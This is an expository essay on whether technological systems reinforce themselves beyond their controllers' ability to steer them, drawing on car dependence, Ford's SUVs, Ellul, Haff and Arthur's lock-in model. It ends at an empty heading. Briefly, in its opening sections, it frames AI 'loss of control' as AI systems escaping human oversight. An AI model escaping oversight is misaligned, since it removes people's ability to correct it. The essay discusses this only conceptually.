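# Whether socio-technical systems can become self-reinforcing systems that their controllers cannot steer

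## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that work together and are hard to understand separately. One example is an electricity grid together with its operators, its firms and the laws on who may connect to it. The term began in research on working conditions in industry, and Ropohl's *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* proposed extending it to technology in general. Some thinkers claim that the technology organised society runs on has become one connected system that drives its own growth, and that the people nominally in charge, including heads of corporations, can no longer direct it. Jacques Ellul, a French jurist and social critic, put forward one version of this claim in 1954, and the geoscientist Peter Haff put forward another about sixty years later.

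Car travel is a small example. In many suburbs of rich countries, a household without a car struggles to take part in ordinary life because planners assumed that nearly everyone would drive. In *The political economy of car dependence*, Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on how places become dependent on cars and sorted the causes into five elements: the car industry, the provision of roads and parking, urban sprawl, the weakening of public transport, and a culture of car consumption. Each strengthens the others. New roads make a car more useful and open up land for low-density housing. People who live there need cars, and bus companies find it hard to serve them, so the service worsens and more of them buy cars. Car sales sustain an industry so large that governments rescue it in recessions, and the industry lobbies for more roads. The world had about 20 motor vehicles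 per 1,000 people in 1950 and about 143 in 2015.

Urry (2004), in *The 'System' of Automobility*, had already described the car system as one that reproduces itself and expands. Sheller and Urry, in *The City and the Car*, also described it as both flexible and coercive, because drivers go when and where they please but have little choice except to drive in a landscape arranged for driving.

No mayor, minister or car executive chose the car city as a whole, but many people chose parts of it, some of them at a large profit. Marletto, a researcher at the University of Sassari, credits the rise of what he calls the car regime to purposeful private actors, who used the internal combustion engine to influence markets, then institutions, and finally society. He attributes the failure of later attempts at reform to path dependence, the hold of earlier choices over later ones. Mattioli and colleagues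 call the result a "deeply self-reinforcing system" but still think that people can change it, provided that policy deals with all five elements together. If they are right, no single mayor or company could make that change alone.

### The four premises

The general claim breaks down into four premises:

1. The technologies that organise society form one system.
2. That system reinforces itself.
3. Its controllers cannot steer it.
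4. This bears on whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone may agree that car dependence reinforces itself but deny that cars, banks, power stations and software make up one system. Self-reinforcement alone also does not make a system impossible to steer. Savings at compound interest grow faster as the balance grows, yet the owner can close the account. Some things that nobody can steer, such as the tides, are not self-reinforcing. An author who has shown that a technology's growth reinforces itself must therefore still show that the people in charge cannot steer it.

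Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a professor at Columbia University, has applied the claim to corporate leaders. He wrote that the owners of Google, Facebook or Amazon "are not the masters of our destiny" in the sense that earlier corporate titans were. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who quotes him in Fortune (2022), agrees that the power of technology is making the difference between democracy and autocracy irrelevant, but thinks Guéhenno overstates his case.

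The strongest version of the claim is technological determinism, the view that technology develops autonomously and irrevocably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, ethicists of technology have largely moved away from it, towards the view that technological development results from human choices, though not always in the way people intended. Even if that view is right, a system's controllers may be unable to steer it, because people could freely choose every step in its growth without any of them having a choice that would change the outcome.

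*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that most authors use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems escape human constraint or oversight, and that few define control. The paper takes a broader view, in which people can lose control of something they care about without any machine gaining it, as when litigants swamp a court with fake evidence made by AI. On this view, an economy that nobody can steer and an AI system that nobody can stop are both cases of lost control.

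### Controllers, steering and feedback

A controller is a person or body with formal authority to direct a system, such as a chief executive, a board, a regulator or a government. The definition is based on formal authority so that it leaves open whether that authority has any effect. A transport minister is a controller of the road network even if nothing the minister signs changes the traffic.

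Steering means changing a system's direction towards a chosen goal and correcting it when it drifts. This is close to what Chin and colleagues call control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They exclude foregone conclusions because someone who sets the goal that the sun should rise tomorrow will succeed without controlling the sunrise. Similarly, a chief executive who orders an expansion that market demand would have brought about anyway has not steered the company.

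The words "towards a chosen goal" also matter, because a government may be sure of causing some change in an industry yet unable to choose which change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a person with a pack of cards can draw a card that is red or black on request, but cannot draw a red one on request.

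Edward Lee, an engineer, denies that people ever had much more than this. In *Are We Losing Control?* he argues that technology evolves in a Darwinian way, with engineers producing the mutations and users and their culture determining what survives. He compares directing it to driving a car while every turn redraws the map. He concludes that "we never had control" and so cannot lose it, but he also says that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If the nudges reliably put the supertanker on the course the nudgers intended, then the nudgers were steering it, which conflicts with his claim that we never had control. Chin and colleagues say much the same of other theorists who reject the word "control" while recommending indirect ways of getting results. Lee's argument does support doubt about how reliable the nudges are.

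Feedback occurs when the effects of a system's behaviour influence its later behaviour. Negative feedback counteracts a change. Elkus's *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* gives the example of a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room cools below the set temperature and so brings the room back to it. Positive feedback amplifies a change, whether or not the change is desirable. For example, when a city widens a motorway to relieve congestion, the extra space attracts more traffic, and the new congestion becomes the argument for widening it again. Self-reinforcement is positive feedback in which a system's growth causes it to grow further. Steering depends on negative feedback, because somebody has to notice the drift and counteract it. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication, understood control in general as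 the use of feedback to hold behaviour to a purpose. Whether a controller can steer a self-reinforcing system therefore depends on whether the correction is strong and quick enough to offset the amplification.

### Three meanings of "cannot steer"

People who say that leaders cannot steer a system may mean any of three things:

- **No lever exists.** Nothing that the controllers could do, alone or together, would change the direction. Such a system is unsteerable in the strict sense.
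- **A lever exists, but whoever pulls it is out of the game.** Shareholders or voters replace the leader, or rivals take the business, and the system continues as before.
- **A lever exists that only several controllers can pull together.** Each of them alone achieves nothing that lasts.

All of these cases differ from that of a leader who *will not* steer, meaning one who could act effectively but prefers not to. The remedy there is to persuade or replace the leader. If rivals would overtake any leader who acted, replacing the leader changes nothing, because the successor faces the same rivals. Controllers who could steer only by acting together need an agreement or a law. If no action would change the system's course, people can only adapt.

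The Ford Motor Company's decision in 2000 to keep building sport utility vehicles (SUVs) fits all of these descriptions. SUVs were heavy vehicles that burned more fuel than cars, and American rules allowed them to pollute more. In May of that year, Ford published a report on its corporate citizenship which conceded that there were "very real conflicts" between its business, its customers' choices and sustainability, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ford Sees Image Problems With SUVs*. Ford's chairman, William Clay Ford Jr., was a committed environmentalist, but the company had sold 768,743 SUVs in 1999, a fifth of its sales.

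One can read this as a case in which the executives had no way to steer, because they were only responding to demand that cheap fuel and the layout of suburbs had created. The chairman had told shareholders a year earlier that Ford could make small cars that travel 80 miles on a gallon, but that such cars would help neither the environment nor the company if customers didn't buy them. WardsAuto, a trade magazine, expected Ford to go on making its largest SUVs until people stopped buying them.

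Ford's chairman gave a different defence, saying, "If we don't provide that vehicle, someone else would." *Clean Production*, an essay hosted by Virginia Tech, quotes him alongside the company's report, in which Ford argued that without SUVs it would lose buyers to competitors, most of whose SUVs had higher emissions than its own. By this argument, Ford could stop selling SUVs, but the effect would last only until competitors replaced them.

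If rivals were the obstacle, a rule for all carmakers would remove it, and the US government had the power to make one. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA (2003), set average fuel-economy standards for light trucks, the class that included SUVs, at 21.0 miles per gallon for model year 2005, 21.6 for 2006 and 22.2 for 2007. The increases were small, but the standards applied across the industry, so a company that met them did not lose customers to a rival that didn't have to.

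The decision can also be read as simple unwillingness. *Clean Production* reports estimates by Standard & Poor's analysts that Ford made a profit of $10,000 to $15,000 per vehicle on two large models and up to $18,000 on the largest, the Excursion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, observed that carmakers kept promising voluntary improvements while their trade associations fought binding standards. This opposition is the strongest evidence of unwillingness, because a company that regretted being unable to act alone should have welcomed a rule that also bound its competitors. It is not quite conclusive, because a trade association represents many members and the chairman may not have shared its position.

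### Control by whom, and over what

The Ford case is difficult partly because its readings concern different things. Chin and colleagues insist that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. Ford controlled its own production lines, and when the Excursion sold slowly in 2000, managers cut its output by a quarter. Ford did not control the total number of SUVs Americans bought from all makers, the price of fuel, or the shape of suburbs. The government could set the average fuel economy of new trucks but not how far their owners drove them. A pedestrian who disliked the whole development controlled neither Ford's products nor the road system.

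Elkus traces a similar division in thinking about technology. Engineers in Wiener's tradition worry that a designer will lose control of his own creation. From the late 1960s, critics asked who the designer was and whose needs the design served. A machine can do what its maker intends and still be outside the control of the people who live with it, so "we are losing control of technology" has no definite meaning until the speaker says who "we" are and what they used to control. The maker is also seldom one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the philosophy of technology, companies, regulators and governments make the decisions together, and the consequences appear only at the scale of society, where hardly anyone can trace them to a particular decision.

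### The counterfactual test

The readings differ on whether the outcome would have been different if the controllers had tried to change it. This test adapts a long-standing philosophical analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on abilities gives the analysis as the claim that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. For controllers, one has to apply the test both to a single controller and to all of them together, and to look at the outcome after rivals, voters and shareholders have had time to respond.

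| Situation | One controller tries alone | All controllers try together |
|---|---|---|
| No lever exists | No change | No change |
| Whoever pulls the lever is replaced or overtaken | A change that successors or rivals undo | Depends on whether anything can hold them all to it |
| Only a joint lever exists | No lasting change | Lasting change |
| The controller will not steer | Lasting change | Lasting change |

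Philosophers have found faults in the analysis, and two of them also apply to socio-technical systems. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would take one from the bowl if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Companies may have a similar problem. Suppose that a board would never appoint a chief executive who wanted the company to shrink. The company might shrink if its chief executive tried to shrink it, but nobody who would try can get the job. The test then shows that the chief executive has the power to shrink the company, but not whether anyone willing to use that power could become chief executive.

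The other fault is that a single success or failure proves little about what someone can do. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once, and a good golfer may miss an easy putt. "Trying" must also mean more than announcing a goal. In July 2000 Ford pledged to raise the average fuel economy of its SUVs by 25 per cent, or about 5 miles per gallon, by 2005 (CBS News, *Ford Seeks Better SUV Mileage*). Its SUVs then averaged 18 miles per gallon, and General Motors quickly vowed to beat whatever Ford achieved (Work Truck, *Ford Drops Ambitious Fuel Economy Goal*, 2003). Ford gave up the pledge in April 2003, citing changed business conditions, after improving fuel economy by about 7 per cent in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ford Downshifts Fuel-Efficiency Goal for SUVs* (2003).

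The 7 per cent gain shows that Ford had some control over the fuel economy of its own vehicles. General Motors' reply also counts against the assumption that rivals always punish the company that moves first, although it was only a vow. It is much less clear why Ford missed the other 18 percentage points. Ford may have been unable to afford them, or it may have preferred to spend the money elsewhere, and "changed business conditions" could describe either. The pledge also didn't cover the number of SUVs Ford sold, which Ford never tried to reduce even though this was what its critics most wanted to change.

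## Whether technology forms one system with a direction of its own

The technologies of organised society could form one system in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, they depend on one another, so a breakdown in one place causes trouble in many others. In 2003, for example, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the resulting blackout affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada (Haff 2014, *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*). In the strong sense, they also develop together in one direction, whatever the people who use them want. This is harder to show than dependence, because technologies that depend on one another can still develop in different directions. Ellul and Haff both argue for a common direction, Ellul mainly from history and Haff from physics.

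### Ellul's six features of technique

In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul used "technique" to mean all methods that people have arrived at rationally for the sake of efficiency, including administration, police work and propaganda as well as machines. He thought that until the eighteenth century techniques had been local, slow to change and subordinate to other purposes. For example, the great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers had at least nine forms, which Ellul attributed to the habits and taste of individual smiths, for whom efficiency was one motive among several. Nineteenth-century manufacturers still put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines, but they soon gave this up as wasteful.

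Ellul argued that modern technique is rational and artificial, but thought these features too obvious to discuss at length. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) sets out the six less obvious features.

*Automatism* means that nobody really chooses between methods once their results have been measured. A person comparing two methods can no more decide which is better than decide whether 4 is greater than 3. Ellul says, for example, that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, it is no longer a matter of choice. The fate of the cast-iron flowers fits this description. A society that knew of a more efficient method and kept declining it for other reasons would be evidence against automatism. Patients do this on a small scale whenever they refuse an operation. Ellul also noted that industry first concentrated its plants and then began to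 disperse them. He counted both moves as automatism, because managers had found concentration less efficient "from another point of view". But somebody had to choose which point of view to use, and arithmetic could not settle that choice.

Ellul used *self-augmentation* to mean that technical progress comes out of earlier technical progress. A new technique brings problems that only further techniques can solve, and because it often brings several at once, in several fields, growth accelerates. Heystee applies this to software and argues that engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier techniques had produced so much data. Cases where independent inventors reach the same result support Ellul, since they suggest that existing knowledge had made it the next step. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US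 Patent Office on the same day in 1876. But Ellul makes a stronger claim, that the preceding technical situation *alone* determines the next one, and that a society's wealth or its researchers' outlook does not. He accepted the historian Bertrand Gille's finding that technical progress followed the rhythms of population and the economy, but only for earlier centuries. If research still slows when money runs short, although the technical problems remain, then that pattern has not ended and the technical situation does not determine progress alone.

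Ellul's *unity* is the claim that people cannot keep the parts of technique they like and drop the rest. He thought it was impossible to have nuclear power without nuclear bombs, because research had to produce the bomb first. The history does not support this. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb, although they built it for the bomb project. Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations and no bombs. They used knowledge from the weapons programme, but the shared origin of the two techniques does not force anyone to accept both.

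The *linking of techniques* refers to how techniques gave rise to one another. More productive machines needed new methods of selling, factories drew workers into cities, and crowded cities needed planning and mass entertainment to make them bearable. Schools then had to train people for all of this. Ellul later called such an ensemble a system, and the web page *Ellul and Technique* gives his criteria. Each element has meaning only within the ensemble, a change in one element affects the whole and a change in the whole affects each element, and the elements relate almost exclusively to one another. The blackout of 2003 is evidence that a change in one element spreads to others. The other criteria are doubtful. Spectacles work in a village that has hardly any other modern technique, and the car system described earlier depends on tastes and habits as well as on engines and roads.

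*Universality* means that technique has spread over the whole globe and into nearly every activity. Few people would dispute the global spread, since ports and railways work in much the same way everywhere. The spread into every activity is partly a matter of definition, because Ellul's concept is so wide. A chapter on his work, *The Technological System*, lists counselling, sport and parenting among the fields in which he found technique. Lasting differences between countries that neither climate nor resources explain would count against universality. Ellul knew of such differences. He remarked that a judicial system may work well in France but not in Turkey, and explained this as the fitting of a technique to its surroundings. According to Heystee, he regarded other differences as remnants of older civilisations that would disappear in time.

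*Autonomy* results from the other features together. Ellul held that technique changes politics and the economy, but that they do not govern its progress. Owners may have brought workers into the cities to get rich, but he thought the more basic cause was the technical problem of distributing and consuming what the factories made. He also held that technique is morally autonomous, because people who apply it accept no standard except efficiency. He compared objections in the name of justice or human rights to the ruffled sunshade on Cyrus McCormick's first reaper, an ornament that the makers would drop once it got in the way. (The political theorist Langdon Winner later wrote of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to the means available.) A moral rule that made work less efficient but lasted anyway would count against Ellul's view. The rule that doctors may not experiment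 on patients without their consent is a good candidate, since it slows research and has lasted for decades.

### Autonomy without intentions

Ellul often writes that technique requires or refuses something, as if it were a person. Heystee thinks he did not mean this literally, because technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. The philosopher David Roden reads him similarly in *In and Out of Control*, as explaining by ordinary causes how technical values come to displace others. Roden contrasts this naturalistic account with that of Martin Heidegger, for whom modern technology displaces other ways of relating to Being.

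Suppose a supermarket starts to schedule its staff by computer and cuts its wage bill. A rival's manager copies the method, and a consultant takes it to hospitals. These people all have intentions, but none of them intends the method to spread through the whole economy, and none could stop its spread by giving the method up. It spreads because it works in many places and people can copy it. In this sense a technique can be autonomous without having any intentions.

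Roden splits Ellul's theory into two parts: an account of what technique essentially is, based on efficiency, and an account of the conditions under which it becomes autonomous. He argues that the two conflict, because autonomy requires that people can replicate a technique in different contexts, and a single essence does not allow for this. To explain replication, he turns to Jacques Derrida's idea that a written sign still works apart from its author and original setting. He concludes that technical processes may augment themselves and be uncontrollable, much as Ellul described, but that we have no grounds for saying they prescribe a particular set of values.

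If Roden is right, technology could be out of control without moving in any particular direction. A hospital might use the scheduling software to shorten waiting times while the supermarket uses it to save wages, and the spread of the software would not give them the same goal.

### Haff's six rules

Haff's technosphere includes power grids, banks, farms, governments, religious institutions, office memos and most living people. He treats these as parts of one physical system that extracts energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and uses it to support itself and its parts. He then asks what must be true of any large system that persists, whatever it is made of. His six rules for such systems are based on differences of scale, not on a theory of efficiency. People deal directly with things of roughly their own size, but a transistor is too small for that and a city is too large.

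| Rule | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | A large system cannot act directly on its small parts | An insurer cancels a policy by way of a letter |
| Impotence | Most people cannot noticeably affect a large system | A bureaucracy seldom changes a policy because one person complains |
| Control | Nobody can control a system that has more kinds of behaviour than he has himself | A captain can command a warship because its designers simplified what he has to deal with |
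| Reciprocity | People can interact directly only with systems of about their own size | A driver handles a car, not the transport system |
| Performance | Most people must do some work that supports the system | Employees hold jobs and pay taxes |
| Provision | The system must give most people an environment in which they can survive and function | Cities receive food and fresh water |

Haff admits that the rules overlap, since reciprocity implies both inaccessibility and impotence. The rule of control is his version of W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics.

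Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* observes that people support infrastructure as much as it supports them. They pay for roads and sewers all their lives, and millions work full-time maintaining them. In return they get the means to live. Haff estimates that the human population was perhaps 10 million before technology, compared with 7.2 billion in 2014. Haff also estimates that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems, which means very few could live without those systems.

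The rule of provision covers most people, not everyone, and only as far as the system needs them. A system that let most of its people starve would lose the parts it runs on. But in Haff's terms, homeless people and those too sick to work are broken parts, which the system in effect discards unless someone can make them serviceable again. Haff also thinks that global warming and other environmental damage might one day make provision fail.

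Haff says that the rules are less crisp than laws of physics and set limits rather than make predictions. Their main weakness is the step from survival to purpose. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, adds the rule that every system has an intrinsic purpose, which is to ensure its own survival, but says that this implies neither consciousness nor intention. His earlier argument was that a long-lived system must be able to find energy, since otherwise it would have run down and nobody could now discuss it. This shows that the system has had some way of keeping going, but not that it will resist people who try to change it. A river, for example, can keep going for a long time without having any means of stopping people from damming it.

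Haff thinks that a company, an army or a country would not last long without leaders. In his view, a chief executive's function is to help the company secure resources and react to competition, and he calls leaders who do this, such as Steve Jobs, cooperative. He calls Gandhi and Mandela adversarial leaders, because they changed a system by going against how it worked. He argues that adversarial leaders succeed only when some large pressure, such as political repression, has already bound many others closely together. The technosphere as a whole has no leader of either kind, because nobody designed it and it lacks the lines of command that a ship has. That fits badly with his statement that it "escaped human control" when its parts grew together, which implies that someone once controlled it.

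By 2023 Haff was recommending a compromise in which people would support rising energy use and the extra energy would go to fields such as medicine and carbon capture. But if people can bring that about, they can steer the technosphere to some extent. Ribeiro Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, accepts much of Haff's description but concludes that only humans can reduce the technosphere's resource use and improve its recycling. An essay at Gaian Systems rejects Haff's approach and holds that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable.

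### Technology as a system that refers to itself

Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, argues that technology is what the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a function system, autonomous both from human beings and from the other function systems. Luhmann held that modern society consists of such systems, including law, science and the economy. Each consists of communications rather than people, and he called them self-referential because each builds its next operations out of its earlier ones. Courts, for example, decide cases by reference to statutes and previous judgments. A newspaper campaign may lead to a lawsuit, but it has legal effect only after a court has put the matter into legal terms.

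On this view, a law can disturb engineering but cannot itself produce a technical solution. The American fuel-economy standards, for example, left engineers to work out how to meet them with existing engines and materials. This description seems fair, but it makes autonomy compatible with steering, because a government that wanted lower fuel consumption and got it has steered engineering, even if no official understood how the engines worked.

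Lovasz and Haff also draw the boundary of the system in different places. Haff includes governments and finance in the technosphere, while Lovasz treats law and the economy as separate systems outside technology. This disagreement suggests that whether there is one system depends partly on what the theorist chooses to include.

### Who settled the shape of the bicycle

The best-known opposition comes from sociologists who studied how particular devices took shape. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue for what they called the social construction of technology. The athletic young men who rode the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s thought it fast and enjoyably dangerous, though it now looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle. It was fast because the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Many women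 and older men found it unsafe, and long skirts made it almost impossible to ride. Since these groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for, they also disagreed about what would improve it.

The air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced in 1888, had a similar history. Its supporters valued it because it reduced vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races, then wanted it for its speed. By the end of the century the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres had become the standard form and the argument had ended, which Pinch and Bijker call closure.

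The bicycle case is awkward for automatism because, for some years, calculation could not have identified a single best bicycle. Ellul could answer that calculation took over once the racers had agreed to judge tyres by speed. This is true, but it concedes that people set the standard before the measuring began. A better reply would be that the air tyre satisfied several groups at once and that much the same bicycle then spread around the world. The study shows how social groups settled the form of one product, but it does not show whether any group could have kept mechanical transport as a whole from growing.

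The philosopher Andrew Feenberg found a later example in France, where the state telephone administration gave away Minitel terminals in the early 1980s. These were small screens with keyboards that plugged into the telephone line. Officials thought of them mainly as a source of information, beginning with an electronic telephone directory. Users made them a way to talk to one another, often to strangers and often about sex, and messaging became one of the network's most popular uses. Feenberg concludes that a technology's meaning is not fixed when planners release it, and that ordinary people can redirect it.

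The users changed what Minitel was for, which counts against any view that a technology alone determines how people live with it. But the officials, who were its controllers, did not get the network they had planned, and the users redirected it by using it more, so the system grew. Haff's account allows for this. He describes how people discover new wants when a technology spreads, as they did with smartphone apps, and how meeting those wants makes it spread further.

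Edward Lee, who argues that people never had control of technology, agrees with neither camp. In *The Coevolution* (2020) he argues that technology and people shape each other, somewhat as two species do when they evolve together. Bees and flowers, the usual example in biology, would not have their present forms without each other, though neither designed the other. Lee therefore objects to the idea that engineers create technology from the top down, and he would object equally to the idea that it develops independently of people.

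Lee also differs from Ellul about the past. Ellul claims that people have lost control of their techniques, which requires that they once had it. He writes that they controlled the use of techniques "almost unconsciously" because change was so slow. But steering as defined here needs a chosen goal, and nobody chooses a goal unconsciously. Ellul describes a long period in which techniques changed slowly enough for people to adjust, which is close to what Lee means by coevolution. Lee seems to be right on this point. The modern difference, if there is one, is therefore in how fast and how widely techniques change, rather than in people losing the ability to steer them.

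### An abstraction as an actor

Critics often charge that theorists like Ellul treat an abstraction as if it could act. One can test this by rewriting the theorists' sentences with people as the subjects and seeing what remains of the claims. Heystee attempts something similar, speaking where possible of people who perform technical operations. Most of the six features can be restated this way with little loss, but he admits that he can't always do so, particularly for autonomy, the most important feature. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without" becomes the claim that people who apply techniques ignore every consideration except efficiency, which is false of many engineers, managers and doctors.

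Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, asks whether globalised technology is a strategy of humans in relation to nature or a strategy of some humans over others. Marletto's private actors, who purposefully promoted the car, fit the second description. Explaining the car city by the requirements of technique, or by humanity's choice, leaves out the companies that profited from it. This objection applies less to Haff than to Ellul, because Haff deliberately asks what would be true of any large system, whoever profits from it. But his rules therefore don't distinguish a technosphere steered mostly by a few companies from one that nobody steers.

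The other charge is that the thesis cannot be refuted. Ellul has an answer for most counterexamples. If managers abandon an efficient method, on his account they have found one that is more efficient in some other respect. He does not count a driver who kills his neighbour with a car as an example of technique. He also interprets variety in opposite ways, taking the nine forms of the Swiss sword as evidence that smiths had been free, but the thirteen types of French military aircraft in his own day as evidence that engineers were not.

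The last example is less of a problem for Ellul than it seems, because he gives different causes for the variety in aircraft and in swords, and one can check them. He is right if the aircraft differ in ways that suit their tasks and the swords differ in ways that made no difference in battle. His claim about the bomb was also specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim that moral rules give way when they become a disadvantage is testable if one decides in advance how long a rule has to last. But the statement that every choice was efficient from some point of view is untestable, since any choice would satisfy it. Haff's division of leaders into cooperative and adversarial is untestable too, unless one can tell which kind a leader is before knowing whether the system survived.

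### Each side at its own scale

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, thinks that those who stress the autonomy of technology and those who stress social choice can both be right, under different conditions, and that the most important condition is the scale of analysis. Pinch and Bijker studied one product over a few decades and found groups that wanted different things and an outcome that was open for years. Ellul and Haff wrote about whole civilisations over centuries. At that scale, an observer sees the worldwide spread of motor vehicles but not the quarrel over tyres.

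Haff's own method illustrates how both descriptions can be true. A traffic engineer timing the lights at a junction has to consider individual cars, but someone studying the flow on a region's main roads can ignore them and use traffic density. The two descriptions are equally accurate, but each omits information needed for the other task.

The proposal explains why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments, but it does not show that technology is autonomous at the large scale. A large-scale pattern can be regular and still be open to change. Traffic density does not depend on what any one driver does, but a lower speed limit or a toll changes it. To show that nobody can steer the whole system, one has to identify what would undo interventions like these. Ellul's answer was the pursuit of efficiency, and Haff's was the physical requirements a system must meet to persist.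 Dafoe's is economic and military competition, which leaves societies few options if they are to keep up with their rivals.

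## How technical systems come to reinforce themselves

Anyone who wants to stop a system that feeds its own growth needs to know how strongly it does so. Loop gain measures this as the amount of further growth that one unit of growth causes. Suppose a town acquires 100 more cars, and the roads and parking the council builds for them lead other households to buy 50. Those 50 lead to 25 more, then to 12 or 13, and the total approaches 200. The loop gain, *r*, is 0.5. When *r* is below 1, one unit of growth yields 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) units in total, which is 2 units at a gain of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. When *r* is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before and growth never ends, and when *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

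A self-reinforcing system is therefore not necessarily unstoppable. At a gain of 0.9, it multiplies every outside push by ten, but its growth dies away once the pushes stop. A controller can also reduce the effect of a push without breaking the loop, since lowering the gain from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total from 10 units to 5. A gain above 1 cannot last forever, because a town runs out of drivers and land, but it can last long enough for a country to rebuild itself around the car.

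The gain of a loop with several links is the product of the links' gains, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If several loops run through the same quantity, their gains add up. This is relevant to Mattioli and colleagues' advice that policy should address all five elements of car dependence together. If each element formed a loop with a gain of 0.3, the total would be 1.5. A government that broke one loop would leave a gain of 1.2, and the number of cars would keep growing by itself. Breaking a second loop would reduce the gain to 0.9, and the growth would gradually stop. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but they show how one reform could fail to stop the growth and a second, no stronger, could succeed.

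### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Feedback can also settle which technology a society uses. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several firms each gained from growing larger, the one that got a good start would take the market, but he couldn't say which firm that would be (Santa Fe Institute, *W. Brian Arthur*). The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the build-up of a market as a random process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the final version of the model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

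In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Arthur used symbols, but suppose, for example, that half of the adopters initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later adopters. The value may rise through experience, as when engineers improve an aircraft after watching it in service. It may also rise because more users are connected. A railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the lines it meets use the same one, as the economic-history entry *Path Dependence* points out.

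At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with equal probability at each arrival. If A gets 20 adopters ahead, the extra adopters are worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, which exactly cancels the other group's preference for B. Once A leads by more than 20, that group chooses A too, so every later adopter does. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. Mathematicians call such a threshold an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it never comes back. With these numbers, it takes 441 adopters on average for one technology to win. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can be sure that one technology will win, but cannot be sure which. An early lead of only 10, gained by chance, raises A's chance of winning from a half to about three-quarters.

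If a planner wants people to choose B when A is already 100 ahead, the lead makes A worth 10 more to everybody. Adopters who lean towards B prefer it by 2 before the lead is counted, so the planner must pay each of them just over 8 to choose it, and each of those who lean towards A just over 12. A subsidy of 7 would change nobody's choice, and A's lead would keep growing. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies cannot bring back an excluded technology, but large ones may drive out the dominant one.

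The payments don't have to continue for ever. Each adopter who takes B reduces A's lead by one and so makes the next adopter cheaper to persuade. After B has pulled more than 20 ahead, the planner can stop. The total cost depends heavily on when the planner begins:

| A's lead when the planner begins | First payment to an adopter who leans towards B | First payment to an adopter who leans towards A | Average total cost until B wins unaided |
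|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | about 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | about 41 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | about 525 |
| 200 | 18 | 22 | about 2,030 |

Doubling the lead from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the cost of reversing it. Lock-in means that no single adopter would pay to switch, but a planner with enough money to pay for all the adopters together can still reverse it. Under the counterfactual test, whoever can pay that total therefore has a lever.

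Arthur defined "historical small events" as anything outside the observer's knowledge, and his examples include a timely lobbying effort as well as a dog running into the road. Some readers have nevertheless taken him to mean that winning technologies owe everything to chance. His account of the car fits either reading. He thought that petrol gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that large producers such as Ransom Olds then magnified the lead. Marletto's purposeful private actors could have been at work in those years, and we cannot rule out that someone was steering by using a model that treats their decisions as random.

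In this model, the winning technology can be worse than the loser, but it need not be. In the example above, it makes no difference overall which technology wins, as in Arthur's simplest case, driving on the left or the right. With different numbers, the outcome can be bad. Suppose that A is worth 10 to everyone at the start and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth 8 but gains 0.2. The first person sensibly chooses A, which is worth more at the time, and everyone after does the same. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 20 to the next person and the untried B is still worth 8, although B would have reached 28 if all of them had chosen it.

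Some technologies do not become locked in. Suitable sites for dams run out, so hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, and Arthur expected technologies like that to share the market. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of experience level off before either dominates.

The model has a more basic limit when applied to the claim about self-reinforcing systems. Adopters arrive at the same rate whatever others have chosen, so feedback changes how they divide between A and B but not how many there are. The model can explain why most cars burn petrol, but not why there are more cars every decade. Explaining that growth requires a feedback loop that enlarges the whole market.

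### The keyboard and the reactor

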